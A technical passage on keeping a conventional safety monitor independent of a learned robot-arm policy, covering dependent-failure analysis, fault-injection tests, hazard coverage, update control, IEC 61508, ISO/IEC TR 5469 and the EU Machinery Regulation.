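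Even a realistic penalty may not prevent this. Suppose one sorting cycle takes 10 seconds, working very close to the limits saves half a second, and each stop loses a minute. Working this way saves time overall as long as it causes fewer than one stop in 120 cycles. The policy could therefore settle at almost three demands an hour, 300 times the rate in the earlier example. At that rate, if the monitor failed, the next demand would nearly always come before the self-test found the fault. Hazardous events would rise from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, with no change to the monitor.

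Engineers can penalise stops more heavily, or train the policy with a limit of 240 mm/s when the monitor enforces 250 mm/s. The strength of the effect in practice is unclear. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the monitor's alerts in training, which might make the controller safer, would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

### Monitors learned from data

A fixed-limit monitor cannot detect that a policy is failing at its task if the policy stays within the limits. Researchers have therefore developed monitors that learn what normal operation looks like, but these often depend more closely on the policy.

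*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it supervises and predicts how risky that component's output is. It therefore has the same weakness as a monitor that shares the policy's camera.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for inconsistencies in the policy's behaviour over time and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is making progress. The method needs no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare. But a policy can be wrong and still behave consistently. For example, its successive plans may agree perfectly while it moves the arm steadily towards a worker it has not detected.

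#### A learned safety certificate on a robot policy

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned monitor with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each robot state. The number must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it must not rise as the robot moves. If both conditions hold, a robot that starts in a state with a value of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

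A certificate learned from data may be wrong, or may stop being valid when conditions change. The monitor therefore collects evidence against it. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each step it multiplies the score by

1 + λδ

where δ is the change in the certificate's number and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If the number keeps rising, the score grows, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a constant threshold of 10, a valid certificate would trigger a false alarm in at most 10% of runs. For the robot, the researchers chose a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10. This gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee to about 27%.

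While the policy performed three tasks, including putting a bowl on a plate, the researchers introduced faults such as rotating its motion commands or pushing the robot's hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the robot left a box-shaped workspace.

| 180 runs with faults | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the box | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no stop | 137 | 83 | 12 |
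| Original policy, stopped at the alarm | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Updated policy | 33 | 1 | 101 |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 exits (77% coverage), and the monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. The monitor most often missed fast exits, in which the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps. To trigger an alarm by then, the score would have had to grow by about 4% at every step from the start.

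A fixed-limit monitor would suit this hazard better because it can directly compare the arm's position with the walls of the box. It needs enough distance to stop but does not need to gather evidence first. Cao and colleagues instead designed their monitor to detect when a certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, and they state that it does not predict every unsafe exit.

The last row shows how much a new policy can change the demands on a monitor. After the researchers corrected the policy's action outputs, the share of runs with an alarm fell from 76% to 18%. Only one run left the box, which is too few to tell whether coverage also fell, as it did for the simulated car.

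The method also allows engineers to retrain the certificate and the policy on the same recorded runs, so errors or gaps in that data could affect both. In one of the researchers' simpler test systems, alarms occurred in 47% of runs even though none became unsafe, and retraining the certificate alone removed every alarm. This helped there, but the same step could remove justified alarms if the recordings contained too few dangerous situations.

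### Monitors with machine-checked rules

At the other extreme, a monitor can be simple enough that a computer can check proofs about its rules. Rashid's Lean monitor compares its measurements with fixed thresholds and selects one of four responses, from continuing normally to an emergency stop. The proofs cover every combination of thresholds and measurements. They show, for example, that the robot continues normally only if the calculated risk level is "safe", and that the monitor always selects the mildest response its rules allow.

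Rashid runs the same functions that he proves correct. In many other projects, a programmer has to translate a verified design into separate code and may introduce a mistake. Rashid also ran the monitor in seven situations. When a person was at a safe distance but the robot moved too fast, the monitor slowed it down, and when the contact force was too high, the monitor commanded a protective stop.

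The learned certificate's 77% coverage and Rashid's proof, which covers all cases, measure different things. Cao and colleagues counted how often a robot left its workspace, whereas Rashid proved that a program follows its rules and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the proof is good evidence for a low pB, and retraining the policy does not weaken that evidence. But the proof does not show that the thresholds suit the robot, since every theorem would still hold if an engineer entered a stopping threshold of 50 mm instead of 500 mm.

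## Showing that a monitor is independent and keeping it so

A proof about a monitor's rules covers only the monitor. To show that no single cause can make both the monitor and the policy fail, an integrator has to examine everything the two share, and do so again whenever the arm changes.

### Dependent-failure analysis

Engineers call this examination a dependent-failure analysis, because it looks for both cascading and common-cause failures. It has four steps:

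1. Draw both signal paths. On the example arm, the controller's path runs from the camera through the policy's computer and the motion software to the drives. The monitor's path runs from the encoders through two processors to the contactor and the STO inputs. The drawing should also include the power supplies, clocks, networks and settings files that each path uses.
2. List everything the two paths share. Some shared items appear on no circuit diagram, such as the configuration tool, the technician and the air in the cabinet.
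3. For each item, ask whether its failure could create a demand, and whether the same failure could stop the monitor from meeting that demand.
4. Where both answers are yes, remove the shared item, detect its failure in time, or justify leaving it.

The table below covers a system in which the policy's computer is in the robot controller's cabinet and uses the same 24 V supply. Each joint has one encoder, on the motor. The integrator trained the policy in a simulator built from a floor plan, and took the coordinates of the forbidden zone from the same plan.

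| Shared item | Failure | Creates a demand? | Defeats the monitor? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The coupling slips | Yes | Yes | Detect it with a second encoder on the joint |
| Zero position | A technician enters a wrong value | Yes | Yes | Detect it with a reference switch before the first automatic run |
| Tool data | The program selects the short gripper when the long one is fitted | Yes | Yes | Remove the selection by always assuming the long gripper |
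| Floor plan | The plan shows the worker 100 mm from the real position | Yes | Yes | Detect it by measuring the zone on site |
| Configuration network | The policy's computer changes a limit | Yes | Yes | Remove the connection |
| 24 V supply | A surge damages the electronics | Yes | Yes | Detect it with voltage supervision, and justify the remaining risk with surge tests |
| 24 V supply | The power fails | No | No | None, because the arm stops |
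| Cabinet | The air overheats | Yes | Yes | Detect it with a temperature sensor that stops the arm |
| Brakes | The linings wear | No | Yes | Detect it with a brake test |

The floor plan is easy to miss as a shared dependency because neither computer has a fault when the plan is wrong. If the plan places the worker too far from the robot, the policy learns to reach into the space where the worker actually stands, and the monitor allows the motion.

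A single "yes" still needs attention. Worn brakes, for example, can prevent a stop but don't make the policy misbehave. They are therefore not a shared cause, but they belong in the analysis of the safety function itself.

A remedy can introduce a new shared item. For example, if the remedy is a second encoder, a technician might zero both encoders at the same wrong mark. The analyst therefore has to add each remedy to the drawing and repeat the questions.

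The remaining risks also add up. Suppose the designer allows 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour from all shared causes. If five rows of the table each leave 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit even though each row alone is below it.

### Annex E of IEC 61508-2

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 requires designers to allow for common-cause failures when they calculate a failure rate. Part 6 gives the detailed method, which scores a design to estimate its beta factor, but only as guidance.

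The 2025 voting draft of the third edition makes common-cause analysis a requirement by adding a normative Annex E, "Common Cause Failure Analysis". The annex covers the method, how common-cause failures propagate, the architecture, the analysis and the causes that can start such failures. IEC describes its list of initiating causes as non-exhaustive, so a designer cannot rely on that list alone. A good beta score alone should therefore no longer be enough to claim conformity.

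The table above is still needed with the new annex, because Part 2 applies to the elements of the safety-related system and an uncertified task controller is not one of them. An integrator who analyses only the monitor's two channels could satisfy the annex and still miss a cause of failure that the monitor shares with the policy.

For some years, references to "Annex E" will need to give the date of the edition. In the 2010 edition, Annex E covers redundancy on a single chip. IEC is moving that material to a new document, IEC 61508-2-1, so a certificate that mentions Annex E without a date could refer to on-chip redundancy or to the different subject that Annex E covers in the new edition.

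The third edition makes other changes that affect the evidence for independence. It adds requirements for diagnostic functions, the self-tests that many of the responses in the table rely on. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) reports that the edition clarifies how to handle hidden failures in these diagnostics and updates the techniques for freedom from interference between programs on one computer. The edition also begins to address how machine builders can use complex equipment developed for cars, such as 3D lidar.

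IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. After the vote, IEC's project entry still listed the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

### Fault-injection tests

The analysis predicts what happens when a shared item fails. Engineers can test the prediction by causing the failure deliberately (fault injection) and measuring whether the arm stops and how quickly.

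| Fault | How to inject it | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | A circuit in the cable repeats the last valid signal while the joint moves | The arm stops before the tool can reach the zone |
| Fast clock | A signal generator replaces one processor's oscillator and runs 2% fast | The comparison of clock counts stops the arm |
| Voltage dip | A programmable supply drops from 5 V to 4 V for 5 ms | The monitor's outputs switch off and stay off |
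| Corrupted memory | A debugger flips one bit of the speed limit, which changes 250 to 2,298 mm/s | The comparison with the inverted copy stops the arm |
| Overload | Test programs fill the policy computer's processor, memory and network | The monitor still reacts within its time limit |

The test result can depend on where the engineer injects the fault. If the circuit freezes the encoder signal only on the path to processor A, the test checks the comparison between the two processors. To check the shared cause, the engineer has to freeze the signal before the cable divides. An integrator reading a supplier's test report should therefore check the injection point as well as the result.

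Many faults also stay hidden until the monitor has to act. An erroneous speed limit of 2,298 mm/s has no effect while the tool moves at 200 mm/s. If the memory check catches the error, the arm will stop at once. If the arm doesn't stop, the engineer should then command 300 mm/s to find out whether any other protection works. The cell must be empty during these tests because the arm may not stop.

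#### Measuring reaction time under load

In the overload test, the engineer repeatedly drives the tool past 250 mm/s and measures the time until the motors lose torque. A separate instrument should record this time, because a fault that delays the monitor may also delay its log entries.

The longest reaction time matters more than the average. Suppose the monitor and drives always react within 20 ms when the policy's computer is idle, but occasionally take 27 ms when it is busy. With a 27 ms reaction, the tool in the earlier lunge would reach 385 mm/s and need about 23 mm to stop instead of 18 mm. A 20 mm margin would pass a test with the computer idle but fail one with it busy, even if only one measurement in a thousand took 27 ms.

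The avionics measurements by Mutuel and colleagues, described earlier, are a published example of an overload test, though not on a robot. Cao and colleagues injected faults while a robot policy was running, but they tested whether a monitor could detect a misbehaving policy, not whether one fault could disable both the policy and the monitor.

Simulation cannot replace these tests, because a simulated monitor usually has no oscillator or power supply that can fail. Yang and colleagues recommend following simulator benchmarks with hardware tests, including tests of stopping time, separation distance and whether the fallback activates.

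#### Limits of fault injection

If an engineer flips 300 randomly chosen bits in the monitor's memory, one at a time, and the arm stops safely every time, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such flips would go undetected.

But that result would apply only to single flipped bits. It would not show how often real faults occur, or what happens when heat damages several components together. Engineers also cannot inject a cause they have not thought of. None of the tests in the table would reveal that the floor plan was wrong, because the monitor would stop the arm exactly where the plan specified.

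### Which hazards depend on the policy

Before deciding what to repeat after a change, an integrator needs to know which hazards the monitor covers. Yang and colleagues propose a measure of this:

coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier / all critical hazards

A critical hazard is one judged intolerable in the risk assessment. A policy-independent barrier is a protection that does not rely on the learned policy, such as a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit or a separately enforced speed limit.

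The example arm might have five critical hazards:

| Hazard | Policy-independent barrier |
|---|---|
| The tool moves too fast | Speed limit |
| The tool enters the worker's zone | Forbidden zone |
| A raised joint falls after a stop | Mechanical brake |
| The arm presses a sharp bracket into a hand outside the zone | None |
| The gripper drops a bracket onto a foot | None |

The coverage is 3/5, or 60%. A guard over the sharp edge of the gripped bracket would raise it to 80%.

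The percentage is easy to inflate. If the integrator listed excessive speed as six hazards, one for each joint, the arm would have ten critical hazards, eight of them with barriers. Coverage would rise to 80% without any change to the arm. The measure also counts a barrier in full even if it shares an unchecked encoder with the controller. Yang and colleagues state that the measure covers neither the remaining risk nor readiness for certification, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and integrity.

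The list of uncovered hazards is more useful than the percentage. Retraining the policy may invalidate the evidence about the sharp bracket and the dropped bracket, because only the policy prevents those accidents. Under Yang and colleagues' approach, the integrator rechecks the evidence for the other three hazards mainly when the barrier, its sensors, its timing or the operating conditions change.

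### Changes that keep the claim intact

The integrator can install a new version of the policy without changing the certified monitor if the safety argument already holds for any command the policy could send, and if the monitor's limits are based on what the motors can do rather than on how the old policy behaved. The integrator still has to update the expected number of demands on the monitor. Many other changes require the integrator to revisit part of the analysis.

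| Change | Effect on the independence claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same size and same computer | Usually none | Estimate of the demand rate |
| Larger policy in the same cabinet | Reopens heat, power and shared network use | Temperature, voltage and overload tests |
| Policy moved into the robot controller | Reopens almost everything | The full analysis |
| New gripper or heavier load | Reopens tool and payload data | Position check and stopping tests |
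| Faster motors or higher acceleration | Reopens the stopping distance | Stopping tests and zone margins |
| New speed limit or zone | Reopens the settings and the floor plan | Measurement on site |
| New encoder | Reopens the zero position | Reference check |

Changing the gripper (fourth row) may be more dangerous than changing the weights, though the weights get the most attention in a project built around a learned policy. A technician can fit a new gripper in ten minutes without telling anyone who works on safety.

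Small updates can also have unexpected effects. In a hypothetical case from Yang and colleagues, new camera firmware leaves a mobile robot's success rate at 96% but raises the control loop's 99th-percentile latency from 72 ms to 128 ms, past the 100 ms deadline. A team that tracked only completed tasks would not notice the delay. On the example arm, the monitor would stop the late policy as it would any other bad policy, but if the monitor also used the camera, the update would break the safety function.

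Yang and colleagues therefore advise freezing and identifying everything that is deployed together: the policy's weights, the software around it, the firmware, the calibration, the safety controller and the permitted operating conditions. They would first run an update without letting it move the robot, then release it to a few robots, compare it with the old version, and either extend the release or roll it back based on preset thresholds.

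The IEC draft similarly requires designers of the safety-related system to give each configuration item a unique identifier, including the safety analysis, test results and software tools as well as the product. They must also prevent unauthorised changes and ensure that only compatible versions are used together. For the arm, a stored set of limits should therefore list the monitor firmware, robot model and gripper it was checked for.

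The evidence can weaken even when nobody changes anything. Yang and colleagues give an example of a robot that has a deadline of 100 ms and may act unsafely in at most 1% of runs. In tests before release, it acts unsafely in 4 of 1,500 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.61%, and its latency is 60 ms. In a later check, it acts unsafely in 10 of 2,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.85%, and its latency is 88 ms. The robot still passes, but its timing margin has shrunk from 40 ms to 12 ms. An integrator could track the monitor's reaction time in the same way and investigate before it exceeds the limit.

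European law is another reason to plan updates in advance. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that people who modify machinery will have to assess risk under the new Machinery Regulation. Its definition of "substantial modification" includes digital changes only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them. A manufacturer that expects monthly policy updates should therefore specify from the start what an update may alter.

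### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts uses of AI into levels, two of which could fit a learned policy that works under a conventional monitor. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the report |
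|---|---|---|
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system |
| D | Not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | AI separated by a sandbox or hypervisor |

At level D, designers can use the existing functional safety standards with any kind of AI, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At level C, it must finish learning beforehand. The report also describes a class of AI, Class III, for which no adequate methods of reducing risk are known at level C or above. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into this class or the one below.

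Every robot policy affects how often the monitor has to act. On a literal reading of the example, the bracket-sorting policy is therefore at level C and might have no recognised route to approval. The argument for level D is that the monitor can meet any demand at any rate, so a change in the rate doesn't affect its ability to act. That argument fails if the monitor needs a low demand rate, as a category 2 design does when its self-tests must run 100 times as often as demands occur. An integrator who wants to claim level D should show that the monitor, including its brakes, can handle the highest rate the policy could produce.

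The report also describes a non-AI function, which it compares to a "safety cage", that keeps an AI system inside a safe envelope. It says that limiting each output is usually not enough for a system that responds slowly. A moving arm cannot stop the instant a command changes, so the envelope has to allow for its worst-case motion. But if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and loses its advantage.

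If the monitor itself uses AI, designers have to consider how independent it is from the AI it supervises. The report suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, among other forms of diversity. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. This is hard to demonstrate by simulation, which can reveal joint failures only in the situations that engineers simulate.

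TR 5469 contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them. The first part sets requirements and explicitly covers using non-AI safety functions to keep a system that uses AI safe, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The second part is guidance, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* gives it almost the same scope. The third part will contain examples. Voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

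The third edition of IEC 61508 will not fill the gap. Anton Alexeev, writing for Gofore, reports that it makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but doesn't go into detail. He suggests that the subject is still far from ready.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that a corrigendum changed the date from 14 January, which older documents give.

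The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. The example arm's learned policy ensures no safety function, so it should fall outside these categories as long as the conventional monitor provides the protection. The requirement could, however, apply to a learned person detector that decides when the arm may speed up.

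The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation does not explicitly define the term in technical language. A manufacturer might argue that a detector with frozen weights no longer evolves, while an authority might reply that its behaviour evolved during training.

The Regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A conventional monitor can enforce the movement space but not the task, because it has no information about which tray the brackets belong in.

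#### The 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. In 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act by moving machinery to a part under which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

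The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lets manufacturers use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

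Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers without guaranteed protection for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The forklift also keeps no record that could explain why. In their example, the AI performs the safety function. On the bracket-sorting arm, the monitor would still enforce its speed limit and forbidden zone if the policy made a similar mistake.

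The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as automation or performance does not count, but AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" does. The definition does not specify whether to assume the monitor is working when judging the failure. Almost any policy that moves a strong arm could endanger somebody without the monitor, but if an independent monitor is in place, a manufacturer has a good argument that the policy's failure leads only to a stop.

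The answer may matter less for this arm because the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation's list of products that need it covers machine learning that ensures safety functions, which the arm's policy does not currently do. If an integrator started to rely on the policy to keep the arm away from the worker, both the arm's regulatory position and the safety argument would change.
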